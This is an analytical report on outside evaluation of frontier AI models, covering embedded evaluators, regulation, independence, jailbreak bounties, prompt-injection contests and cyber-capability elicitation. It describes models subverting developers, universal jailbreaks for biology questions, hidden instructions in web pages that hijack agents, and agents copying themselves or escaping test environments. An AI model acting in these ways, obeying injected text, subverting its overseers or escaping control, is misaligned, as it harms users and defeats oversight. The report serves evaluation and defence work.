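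Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. An evaluator who saw only the finished model could make progress on whether tests can provoke subversion, but could learn little about what training rewarded or what models attempted during internal use.

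### The EU Code and AEF-1

The safety and security chapter of the EU Code, published in July 2025, goes further than asking for appropriate access. Companies that sign it commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, in addition to testing the models themselves. A company may skip the outside evaluation only if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be acceptable, or if the company searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

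The Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding and requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. A signatory can point to the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that doesn't sign must show compliance in some other way. The Act's timetable let the European Commission start enforcing these duties with fines in August 2026. The promise to bring in outside evaluators comes from the Code rather than the Act, so a company can decline to sign and argue that its own testing is enough.

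The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has written a standard called AEF-1, which Conrad Stosz, of the evaluator Transluce, and colleagues published in 2025. According to Charnock and colleagues, AEF-1 sets "minimum operating conditions" for an outside evaluation, including enough technical access to assess the characteristics being evaluated.

Under this condition, the access an evaluator needs depends on the claim they want to make. A text box may be enough to measure how often the public version of a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, but it would not be enough to support a claim about how the company trained the chatbot. If an evaluator following the standard had too little access for a claim, they would have to narrow it or turn down the job.

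If both sides start from AEF-1's minimum terms, they can also spend less time negotiating a new contract for every model. But neither AEF-1 nor the Code explains in concrete terms when an evaluator needs black-, grey- or white-box access, which is the gap the taxonomy is meant to fill.

### Security on both sides

Companies have good reason to be careful with access, because someone who steals a model's weights can run it without any of the company's safeguards, and the company can't take it back. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) maps the dangers, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. RUSI, a British defence think tank, published the paper, and Google supported the project.

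Theft of the model is only one of the seven risks they list. An outsider might also reconstruct a model's abilities from its outputs, tamper with it, or learn how to get around its safeguards. The evaluator could expose something by accident, lose a password to an attacker, or keep access after the work ends. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design, so even grey-box access can leak secrets. An evaluator who works for several companies may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

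Evaluators do face these dangers. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's public-facing systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it treated both events as near misses and spent more on security.

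Supporters of deep access reply that the evaluator doesn't need a copy of the weights. A company can keep the model on its own computers and let the evaluator run white-box tests through an interface. It can also limit each person to the information needed for the task, log what they do, and close their accounts automatically. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Financial auditors and penetration testers already handle secrets under similar rules.

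The reply seems strong for most kinds of access, though the controls take staff time and can slow the work. It is weaker for a model that a hostile government would work hard to steal, because each extra person with access is another possible target.

Evaluators also need secrecy. A developer that sees the test questions could train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test would then measure what the model had memorized. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that auditors protect their criteria from gaming. An evaluator may also need to speak to an employee without a manager present, or investigate a suspicion before the company knows about it.

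Evaluators who work inside a company have a harder time keeping their tests private from it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied the METR team with workspace and company equipment. This arrangement keeps Anthropic's confidential information inside the company, but a company can usually see what people do on its own machines. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that hide data even from the machine's owner, could in principle conceal the model's weights from the evaluator and the test questions from the developer. Charnock and colleagues think these tools must become more efficient and less cumbersome before anyone can rely on them at scale. Koivula and Tlaie suggest a simpler measure, a protected channel through which assessors can report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate.

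### Who pays, and who knows whom

Evaluators stay financially independent in different ways. Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute. METR relies mainly on donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. But it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies, for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. This is much less troubling than a fee, although a company could raise METR's costs by withdrawing the free use.

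Critics of METR usually worry more about its social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, and that the legal rules on auditors' independence would probably force METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

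*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives also consider the existing evaluators too close to the companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials respond more generally that the field has always been small and people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to evaluating their models.

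The reply explains the ties but doesn't remove them. METR's published criticism of Anthropic's reports is some evidence that the ties haven't made it uncritical, though outsiders can't tell whether the criticism would have been harsher without them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people wait before moving between a company and its auditor, in either direction. In a field this small, the waiting period could leave auditors short of people who understand the technology.

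Some of the new "independent" work is closer to consulting. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Such work could still make models safer, but it provides less of the outside judgement that independent evaluation is meant to provide.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading company contribute a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, for instance 0.05 per cent, to a common fund. Companies were each spending $19 billion to $100 billion at the time, so each would have contributed roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what large American companies pay for a financial audit. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period so that they didn't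 grow too close to one company.

This would fix the Arthur Andersen problem fairly well, because no assessor could win more work by pleasing a particular client. It would do less about industry-wide bias, since the companies together would still supply most of the money. Contributions would also be voluntary unless a law required them, and the fund would need some way to secure access for its assessors.

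Money may be a smaller obstacle for the best-known evaluators than it was when Koivula and Tlaie wrote in July 2025. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Smaller groups may still find it hard to refuse a developer's fee.

### Too little time

Even a well-funded evaluator with good access can run out of time. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's first year and gives some idea of how much an evaluator can do in a week.

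The institute planned its testing in three tiers. The lightest was a set of automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. The institute thought these tests could spot possible concerns quickly, but with low accuracy and low confidence that they reached the model's best performance. If they turned up something worrying, the next tier added one to two weeks of hand-designed elicitation and some attacks by experts. The most thorough tier could take several weeks and include studies of how much a model helps people with a task.

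By that timetable, an evaluator with less than a week could complete only the lightest tier. A reassuring result would then be weak evidence, though a bad one would still be informative. The institute also acknowledged that it didn't know how well the quick tests predict the results of the slow ones.

Longer windows burden developers, who must keep staff available and may have to delay a release. Charnock and colleagues put the most generous assessments at more than 20 business days. Embedding evaluators reduces the conflict with release dates, because the work can begin during training and continue afterwards. Apollo has four months at OpenAI, compared with the few days it had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, though it has a broader set of questions to answer at OpenAI.

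### Dependence on goodwill

All this access depends heavily on the company's consent. Anthropic compares its METR team to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's findings, but it still decides whether a passage falls within the categories of information it may remove.

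OpenAI's programme shows how a company can offer less than it voluntarily promised. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose its assessors well. But he and other critics argue that the November terms fall short of the pledge, and no law compels OpenAI to improve them.

A company can also let evaluators in and then ignore them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 reports by governments, academics and evaluation organisations. For 154 of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response linked to the finding. Some companies surely fixed problems without announcing it or crediting anyone, so 86 per cent is an upper estimate of how often they did nothing.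 The figure does show how rarely the public can confirm that an evaluation changed anything.

Government testers have also worked mostly by agreement with developers so far. According to Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, the UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2025 the US government refocused CAISI on national security, including the search for hidden vulnerabilities in adversaries' AI systems.

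As of September 2026, American policy relied on voluntary steps. Curi writes that companies were waiting for legislation, or for the White House to go beyond its voluntary framework, while the White House preferred that the industry police itself. One official said that companies so worried about the danger had every right to "throttle their models".

Non-profit evaluators test some American models before release. METR published summaries of such evaluations for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. But the system is voluntary, so METR can't insist on testing the next model.

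Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' voluntary steps were good but that relying on their goodwill wasn't enough. A law could give accredited evaluators a right of access and stop companies from choosing lenient ones, though legislators would have to decide who is qualified while the science is still immature. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

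## The case for open competitions and bounties

Embedded evaluators can work only where a company lets them in, but a member of the public can start testing a model on the day it goes on sale, and may try things nobody at the company would have thought of. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the top performer on the original Arena, Gray Swan's website for attack competitions, was a lawyer from Melbourne.

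Supporters of open competitions and bounties expect a crowd with varied skills, languages and motives to try attacks that no single team would. Suppose, for illustration, that each tester has a 1 per cent chance of thinking of a particular attack. If the testers think independently, the chance that at least one of them thinks of it is 18 per cent in a team of 20 and 99 per cent in a crowd of 500. Adding testers helps much less if they all learned their methods on the same forum.

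The best early evidence came from software security. *AI Safety Bounties*, a study from the first half of 2023 by the think tank Rethink Priorities, cites earlier research on Google's bug bounty for its Chrome browser. Google had paid 31 rewards for bugs it considered clever or novel, and one outsider's attack led to a review of part of the browser that found several more bugs. The researchers who collected these cases called them anecdotal.

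Prizes also buy a lot of effort for the money. In February 2025, Anthropic challenged people to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer questions about weapons of mass destruction. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants produced more than 300,000 chat interactions in about a week, and Anthropic paid four teams a total of $55,000, or about 18 cents an interaction. Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million in prizes for its 8.5 million conversations, or roughly 12 cents each. Neither figure includes staff time or computing.

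A contest can attract many entries for little money without producing useful findings. OpenAI's 2022 ChatGPT Feedback Contest offered 20 prizes of $500 in credits and received 1,500 entries. One researcher told Rethink Priorities that OpenAI's researchers learned nothing valuable from them, but mostly blamed how OpenAI had set up the contest.

Supporters also argue that a company can't easily deny a model's failure once hundreds of strangers have watched it happen. HackerOne, which runs bounties for other companies, announced that one team had passed all eight levels of Anthropic's challenge with a universal jailbreak. But this benefit depends on the rules. OpenAI had still not released the entries to its feedback contest when Rethink Priorities completed its study.

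### How an event is built

An organiser must settle many details before a competition starts, and each one affects what people find. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* sets out the rules of a month-long event held in March and April 2025. UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored its $171,800 in prizes.

Gray Swan hid the names of the target models and warned that it might disqualify anyone who tried to identify them. Anonymity makes it harder for entrants to single out a developer they dislike or one with a reputation for weak safeguards. It also stops them from using what they know about a particular product, which a real attacker would do.

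Entrants tried to make AI agents leak confidential information, pursue unethical or illegal goals, give out information they had been told to withhold, or take forbidden actions. Gray Swan released new tasks in four waves so that latecomers had a chance. There was no prize for reporting unlisted kinds of misbehavior, with one big exception. A $10,000 pot for *over-refusals*, cases where an agent turned down a harmless request, kept a model that refused everything from looking perfect.

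OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March (OpenAI, 2026), shows how a company can use exclusions to steer participants. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that OpenAI won't pay for jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine. This saves a lot of sorting, but it also means OpenAI will learn less about such failures from this bounty, however common they are.

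Gray Swan's general terms required entrants to be at least 18 and excluded people in Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria and Cuba. They also prohibited automated tools. Banning these tools made the contest fairer, but it limited the results to what people could do by hand, while criminals are free to automate their attacks.

Entrants learned immediately from a panel of AI judges whether an attack had worked. Experts from the British and American government institutes calibrated the panel, and entrants could appeal to a human. Fast feedback helps entrants improve their attacks, but it can also help them learn what fools the judges, so an organiser needs people to check some of the successes as well as the appeals.

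Each entrant could score once for each behaviour on each model, so a single trick that worked on nine behaviours and ten models would count as 90 breaks. Other entrants could score with the same trick. Gray Swan was stricter about over-refusals and required each person's submissions to differ meaningfully from one another.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that a larger set of attacks may be one attack repeated, and that training on more attacks left some AI agents easier to hijack.

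Gray Swan awarded about three quarters of the prize money for the number of breaks, through leaderboards and through pools divided equally among all successful attacks. One pool of $15,000 would pay $5 a break if entrants made 3,000 breaks, and $1 at the maximum of 15,000. An entrant with a method that worked was therefore better off applying it everywhere than looking for another. Gray Swan partly offset this by paying $300 to the first person to break every behaviour in a wave on a given model, including the difficult ones.

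Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2024) describes a contest to hijack an AI email assistant. The top four teams shared $10,000, and harder levels earned more points. This design should draw more effort to strong defences, but it gives beginners little reason to enter.

**Data.** Gray Swan asked entrants to keep their attacks private until 30 days after the event, which protected the prizes and helped keep entrants' searches for attacks independent. Entrants gave the company and its partners an irrevocable licence to use and share their submissions for any purpose. Microsoft released its contest's attacks to everyone, in a dataset that *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes.

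### OpenAI's biology bounty

A bounty for a universal jailbreak involves the same decisions as an open competition, but usually has fewer participants and larger rewards. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first entrant to find a single prompt that got ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks, to answer ten biology and chemistry questions, each in a fresh chat. The first team to get all ten answers using several prompts would receive $10,000. OpenAI invited testers it already trusted and vetted other applicants. All participants signed a non-disclosure agreement covering the prompts, the model's answers, the findings and all communications.

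OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) followed in September with the same rewards but added the condition that the attack must not trigger moderation. Entrants now had to get past the filters and monitors around the model as well as its refusals. This is closer to what a real attacker would need to do, since an attacker who triggers moderation may soon lose the account.

By April 2026 OpenAI had cut the test to five biology questions. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, one of the products that run the model, and no longer listed the $10,000 prize. Having fewer questions can make the test much easier to pass. If an attack independently has an 80 per cent chance of working on each question, its chance of clearing all of them in one pass is 11 per cent with ten questions and 33 per cent with five. But the new questions may have been harder, so the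 challenge wasn't necessarily easier.

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6. GPT-5.5 was in scope only through 27 July. Applicants still need approval and must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

The larger reward matters because most people who try will win nothing. A tester who expects to work 100 hours for a 5 per cent chance of success would earn an average of $12.50 an hour from a $25,000 prize and $25 from a $50,000 one. Many skilled security researchers could earn more than that elsewhere. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional flaws in the security of its systems. OpenAI may pay more for these flaws because it cares more about break-ins, but software exploits also have other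 buyers, which pushes up their price.

### Anthropic's bounties

Anthropic has run a similar series. Its *Model safety bug bounty* describes a 2024 programme that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and gave participants early access to unreleased safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's paper on filters that follow a written list of what a model may and may not discuss, reports that 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. One full reward would have come to at most $5 per hour of testing.

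After the public challenge of February 2025, Anthropic returned to invited testers. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced rewards of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated set of filters, again before release. Anthropic said it limited entry so it could reply to submissions promptly.

Anthropic's current *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak, whereas OpenAI's earlier challenges reserved the main prize for the first. Testers therefore have a reason to continue after somebody else succeeds, and Anthropic can learn about several weaknesses instead of one. The payment rises with the detail and accuracy of the answers a jailbreak produces, so one that yields confident but wrong answers earns little. Participants also get free access to the newest model and its filters.

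Anthropic also wants to use the programme to test whether its monitoring detects the attacks, and to give people a legitimate place to report jailbreaks already circulating in public.

### The UK bounty for new tests

In late 2024 the UK institute offered a bounty for new evaluations of what AI agents could do on their own, such as copying themselves across the internet, and for better harnesses for running the agents. It hoped to widen its range of tests and avoid underestimating what models can do.

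Applicants first submitted a design to UK AISI, so they could learn whether the institute wanted an evaluation before building all of it. If the institute approved the evaluation, it gave the applicant £2,000 for computing and offered feedback during the work. It expected to pay £100 to £200 for each hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task. Applicants still bore much of the financial risk, because the full payment depended on the finished work meeting the institute's criteria.

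Bounties may be better value when they pay for good tests rather than good jailbreaks, because a test can be run on every new model until it becomes too easy, while a jailbreak may be useless once the developer changes its filters.

### Gray Swan's relaunch

Gray Swan's arena has grown a lot since its first competition. *Systems online* (Gray Swan, 2024) reports 631 participants, 25 models and $40,000 in prizes for that event. In October 2026, Gray Swan redesigned the site and opened its largest contest until then, with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Entrants tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents would encounter during a task, such as a web page.

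Kahn writes that the public arena offers only models with their safeguards on. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI companies, where participants are vetted and sign non-disclosure agreements, and where the models sometimes have their safeguards removed. The group testing the most dangerous versions of these models is therefore probably much smaller than the public crowd.

Attacking an agent now takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that fewer people were both able and willing to do it, even though the community's chat server still had about 15,000 members. The case for open competitions depends on the number of able and willing attackers, not the number of members. Gray Swan has responded with beginners' challenges, training certificates and a route into paid testing. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical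 field could still become fairly competent without years of experience.

The table compares the main designs.

| Programme | Who can take part | What earns money | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty, from July 2026 | Vetted applicants | A universal jailbreak: $50,000, with smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion | OpenAI, under a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic's current bounty | Accepted applicants | Each novel universal jailbreak: up to $35,000 | Anthropic, which may publish them |
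| UK AISI's bounty, 2024–25 | Individuals and organisations with an approved design | A working test: usually £3,000 to £15,000 | The institute, for testing future models |
| Gray Swan's agent challenge, 2025 | Most adults | Mainly the number of breaks: $171,800 in total | Gray Swan and its partners; entrants may share after 30 days |
| Microsoft's email contest, 2024–25 | Teams | A place in the top four: $10,000 in total | Anyone, through a public dataset |

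### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly say that the biggest rewards go to very narrow questions. A $50,000 bounty may show OpenAI whether a vetted tester can use a jailbreak to get answers to one set of biology questions. It shows almost nothing about chemistry, or about jailbreaks that work on only some of the questions, unless OpenAI chooses to pay for a partial result.

The argument for precise rules is that they attract better people. Organisers of other AI prizes told Rethink Priorities that talented entrants will spend more time on a problem if they know exactly what would win. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI suggested letting testers propose a kind of failure to look for and agree a price with the organiser before starting work, which may avoid this trade-off. The UK bounty, with its approved designs, came fairly close to this. Gleave's approach seems better for exploring unfamiliar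 problems than another list of fixed questions, though somebody has to read all the proposals.

A second complaint is that prizes reward easy wins, and they often do, as the prize pools in Gray Swan's 2025 event show. Organisers can pay more for difficult targets or refuse to pay for repeats, though repeats carry some information. Rethink Priorities thought a single submission would rarely help a developer much, but that the frequency of each kind could show which attacks come most easily to people. A company that wants to know what ordinary misusers will try might reasonably keep the repeats, as long as it doesn't count each one as a new weakness.

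The secrecy of OpenAI's and Anthropic's private bounties is harder to defend. Public results are hard to bury, but these bounties lose most of that advantage because the people who know the results have promised not to discuss them. Anthropic lets participants say they took part but forbids them from revealing a jailbreak without permission, even after the company has fixed it. Rethink Priorities worried that such terms could be worse than having no bounty, by paying people to stay quiet about failures they would otherwise have posted online.

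A company has good reason to keep a working method for extracting biological weapons advice private, but that reason doesn't apply to how many people tried, how long they spent, how many succeeded and how quickly it responded. HackerOne published some of these figures for Anthropic's 2025 challenge without revealing a usable attack.

Open events might also spread dangerous methods, or teach people skills they later misuse. Alex Rice, then the chief technology officer of HackerOne, told Rethink Priorities that well-resourced criminals would find serious weaknesses anyway, and that a bounty raises the chance that well-meaning people find them first. Rice also said that people very rarely learn ethical hacking and then turn to crime. This is persuasive for ordinary software, where the company can usually fix the bug, but less so for AI models, which are harder to repair, so a leaked attack may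 work for longer. Vetting the testers seems worth the loss of variety among them when the subject is biology, but probably not when the risk is that an agent can be tricked into sending a trivial email.

The last objection is that these competitions are unfair to entrants. The sponsors, some of the richest companies in the world, could use everyone's attempts but paid only some of the people who made them. Only four teams won money in Anthropic's 2025 challenge. In Gray Swan's event, entrants got paid only if they had won at least $100, and smaller winnings carried over to later competitions. Anthropic's current terms let it use submitted data indefinitely.

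Participants also gain things other than money. Fewer than 1 per cent of HackerOne's registered accounts had earned a cash prize by 2023, but its surveys have repeatedly found that users care more about learning new skills than about money. Gray Swan offered job interviews to the top ten entrants in its 2025 event, and it promises that its *Proving Ground* will offer weekly practice and build a public record of a tester's work. Non-disclosure agreements limit these career benefits, because a tester who can't describe a finding can't easily show it to an employer. Paying something for serious attempts that fail would be fairer, and might also persuade more experienced people to try.

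Automation may eventually matter more than any of these objections. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models, and calls existing red-teaming methods a bottleneck because they don't scale. Anthropic says its internal method already matches its bounty hunters at finding jailbreaks. But OpenAI doubled its biology reward six days before announcing GPT-Red, so it evidently thought that human testers might find something more, or that making sure was worth $50,000.

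### What Rethink Priorities expected in 2023

Rethink Priorities recommended trying bounties, but expected them to help AI safety less than bug bounties had helped cybersecurity. AI faults are harder to fix, so testers would get slower feedback and companies would gain less. The public record since then doesn't show whether that prediction was right. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that OpenAI rewarded 409 security vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, but the biology programme is too secretive for a fair comparison.

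The study's preferred design was an elicitation bounty, in which an independent group would define dangerous capabilities and pay up to $1 million to anyone who could demonstrate one in a public model. It estimated that a trial would take about $500,000 and four months of staff time. This design has not become the usual one, and the large standing rewards have instead come from developers, who offer them to people who can break the developers' own safeguards. This fits the study's expectation that commercial pressure would do more to address misuse than to address models that pursue their own goals.

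The study also correctly predicted that companies would tend to keep submissions private. It was too pessimistic in predicting that they were unlikely to give bounty hunters more access than the public gets. Anthropic has let bounty hunters test unreleased filters, and Gray Swan's private arenas sometimes provide models without safeguards. Neither offers the deeper access hoped for in the study, such as a view of the model's internal activity or permission to retrain it.

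The main risk it raised was that bounties would become more dangerous as models improved. For instance, a tester might coax a model into copying itself, and the model might do so on the real internet. It recommended a yearly review of whether the public should still be doing this kind of testing. Gray Swan now tries to break out of its own simulated environments before a contest and watches for agents that escape during one. It also bars participants who ignore a misbehaving agent. After the accidents at professional testing firms in 2026, an organiser that admits thousands of amateurs has good reason to take such precautions.

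## Do outside teams draw out capabilities that in-house tests miss?

A capability score is a lower bound, so someone with a better harness, a bigger budget or more skill might get more out of the same model. Researchers call the difference an *elicitation gap*, and it can be large. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 METR finding that, on some tasks, changes in elicitation affected results much more than changes of model version.

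If outsiders are better than developers at drawing out what a model can do, a company could release a model that is more dangerous than its own tests suggest. Supporters of crowdsourced testing think outsiders probably are better, while supporters of developer-led testing expect the developer to get the most out of its own model. Most of the evidence comes from hacking exercises, because a computer can check whether a hack worked.

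### Two early underestimates

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests, and concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. In one group of tests, the model received the source code of a small program and had to find an input that would exploit a flaw in it. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or try again. GPT-4 Turbo scored 5 per cent on these tests.

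Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought this was unrealistically difficult, because human researchers form a guess, test it and revise it. They built a harness called Naptime, which gave models room to reason and tools for reading code, debugging and running scripts. GPT-4 Turbo then scored 71 per cent with one attempt per task and 100 per cent with ten. Extra attempts explain only a little of the improvement, because 20 attempts with Meta's original prompt yielded only 20 per cent.

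Naptime's other famous result, a rise from 24 to 76 per cent on a second group of tests, overstates the harness's effect. Some of the test programs contained an accidental weakness that made them much too easy. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 76 to 55 per cent. Meta's prompt scored 32 per cent on the corrected tests with the same 20 attempts and a better way of detecting crashes, so the harness added about 23 points, compared with only 6 when the model had a single attempt.

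The other early case is InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level *capture-the-flag* tasks, in which the contestant breaks into a system or decodes a file to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. In 2023 its developers reported that GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) reached 92 per cent with GPT-4o after about five weeks of work at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. They mostly used well-known methods, such as asking the model to reason before each action, installing the tools it tried to use and giving it more turns.

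The comparison between 40 and 92 per cent isn't fair, because Palisade also changed the model, dropped 15 tasks and allowed five attempts at each of the rest. But Palisade's harness still did much better when GPT-4o was run in both harnesses on the remaining 85 tasks. GPT-4o solved 79 of them with five attempts in Palisade's harness, compared with 26 with one attempt and 43 with ten in the original.

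Turtayev and colleagues also worried that the models had seen some of the answers in training. When the researchers told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right, although seven of those tasks may have been easy. Memorised answers would help a model in either harness, so they probably don't explain most of the gap.

Both cases show that a first attempt at testing can miss a great deal. They provide much less evidence about in-house teams, because Meta and the InterCode researchers were testing OpenAI's models. In each case, one group of outsiders improved on another's results. Google DeepMind ran InterCode-CTF on its own Gemini 1.0, which solved 24 of 81 tasks, but Palisade's study used only OpenAI's models.

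### Palisade's two contests

Palisade then tried opening the work to everyone. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports on two contests in March 2025 in which AI agents competed against human teams on the same tasks.

The first, AI vs. Humans, ran for 48 hours on Hack The Box, a platform for hacking contests, with a prize pool of $7,500. It had 20 tasks in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Contestants could solve all of them on their own computers. Palisade wanted AI to solve about half the tasks, so it set the difficulty by running its own agent, React&Plan, on similar older ones. In the contest, React&Plan solved 14 tasks, and four of the seven agents solved 19.

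The second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, was a much larger annual event with 8,129 human teams and 62 tasks. Only two AI teams entered, with four agents between them.

| Agent | Who entered it | AI vs. Humans (20 tasks) | Cyber Apocalypse (62 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | A security start-up | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Code, with a contest prompt | Palisade | 19 | 5 |
| FCT | A leading AI developer | 19 | Did not enter |
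| Imperturbable | An individual | 19 | Did not enter |
| Cyagent | Researchers | 18 | Did not enter |
| Project S1ngularity | An individual | 14 | Did not enter |
| React&Plan | Palisade | 14 | 2 |
| Aider | Palisade | Did not enter | 3 |

CAI came 20th in the first contest, in the top 5 per cent of all registered teams and the top 13 per cent of those that solved at least one task. It came 859th in the second, in the top 10 per cent of registered teams and the top 21 per cent of those that solved a task. Petrov and Volkov estimated from the second contest's results that AI could solve about half of the tasks that took a typical successful contestant an hour.

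Palisade's best agent solved only 5 tasks in Cyber Apocalypse. Petrov and Volkov attribute this to its harness, which couldn't interact with remote machines, as about two thirds of the tasks required. The agent could still have attempted the other 20 or so tasks, so the missing feature may not be the whole explanation. The same agent had tied with CAI a week earlier, and a team that had seen only that result would have had no reason to suspect that its harness was inadequate.

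Palisade had difficulty recruiting teams. It invited nine start-ups that build hacking agents, three research teams and two leading AI developers. One research team and one developer accepted, but none of the start-ups did. Three individuals and another start-up contacted Palisade without being invited. Petrov and Volkov had expected start-ups to want the publicity, and guessed afterwards that the ones they invited already had customers or other ways to prove themselves.

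The entrants' effort also varied widely. CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on their harness, while the person behind Imperturbable spent 17 hours adapting existing tools, mostly by adjusting the prompts. Both solved 19 tasks. The extra 483 hours may have improved performance little, or the tasks may have been too easy to show the difference. CAI's much better result in Cyber Apocalypse suggests the second explanation, but Imperturbable didn't enter that contest.

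Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report in *CAI* that their agent won $750, or about $1.50 per hour of development, so the prize evidently wasn't their main reason to take part. They also use their results to accuse the companies that make language models of playing down how well those models can hack. The contest only weakly supports this charge, since a team from one of those companies also solved 19 tasks.

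### How much the contests prove

The gap between 14 and 19 tasks almost certainly reflects real differences between the agents. An agent with a 70 per cent chance on each of 20 independent tasks would solve 14 on average, and would solve 19 or more less than 1 per cent of the time, yet four of the seven agents did so. But some of the differences may come from the models, since Claude Code runs Anthropic's models, whereas Palisade had originally built React&Plan around OpenAI's.

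The contests are weaker evidence that outsiders do better than developers. Of the four agents that solved 19 tasks, one came from an AI developer and another was Anthropic's off-the-shelf coding product with a prompt that Palisade wrote. Only CAI and Imperturbable came from people outside both Palisade and the AI companies. Nobody knows how many of the tasks an in-house safety team would have solved with the same models, which is the most important comparison. React&Plan showed what one small outside organisation could do, and Palisade's own second agent beat it.

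Hacking contests are also unusually easy to score, because a flag is either right or wrong and a computer can check thousands of entries for almost nothing. Judging whether a model's advice would help someone make a biological weapon would take experts, and perhaps laboratory work. A crowd might be just as good at drawing out that advice, but hacking contests can't show this.

Still, Petrov and Volkov make a fair case for elicitation bounties. For $7,500 in prizes and its own staff time, Palisade learned within two days that it had misjudged what current AI could do. Hundreds of capture-the-flag contests already take place every year, so adding AI tracks to some of them would be cheap and would show how the agents compare with people. That seems worthwhile even if outsiders are no better than developers on average, because several teams are less likely than one to miss a given capability.

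### Poor harnesses and good ones

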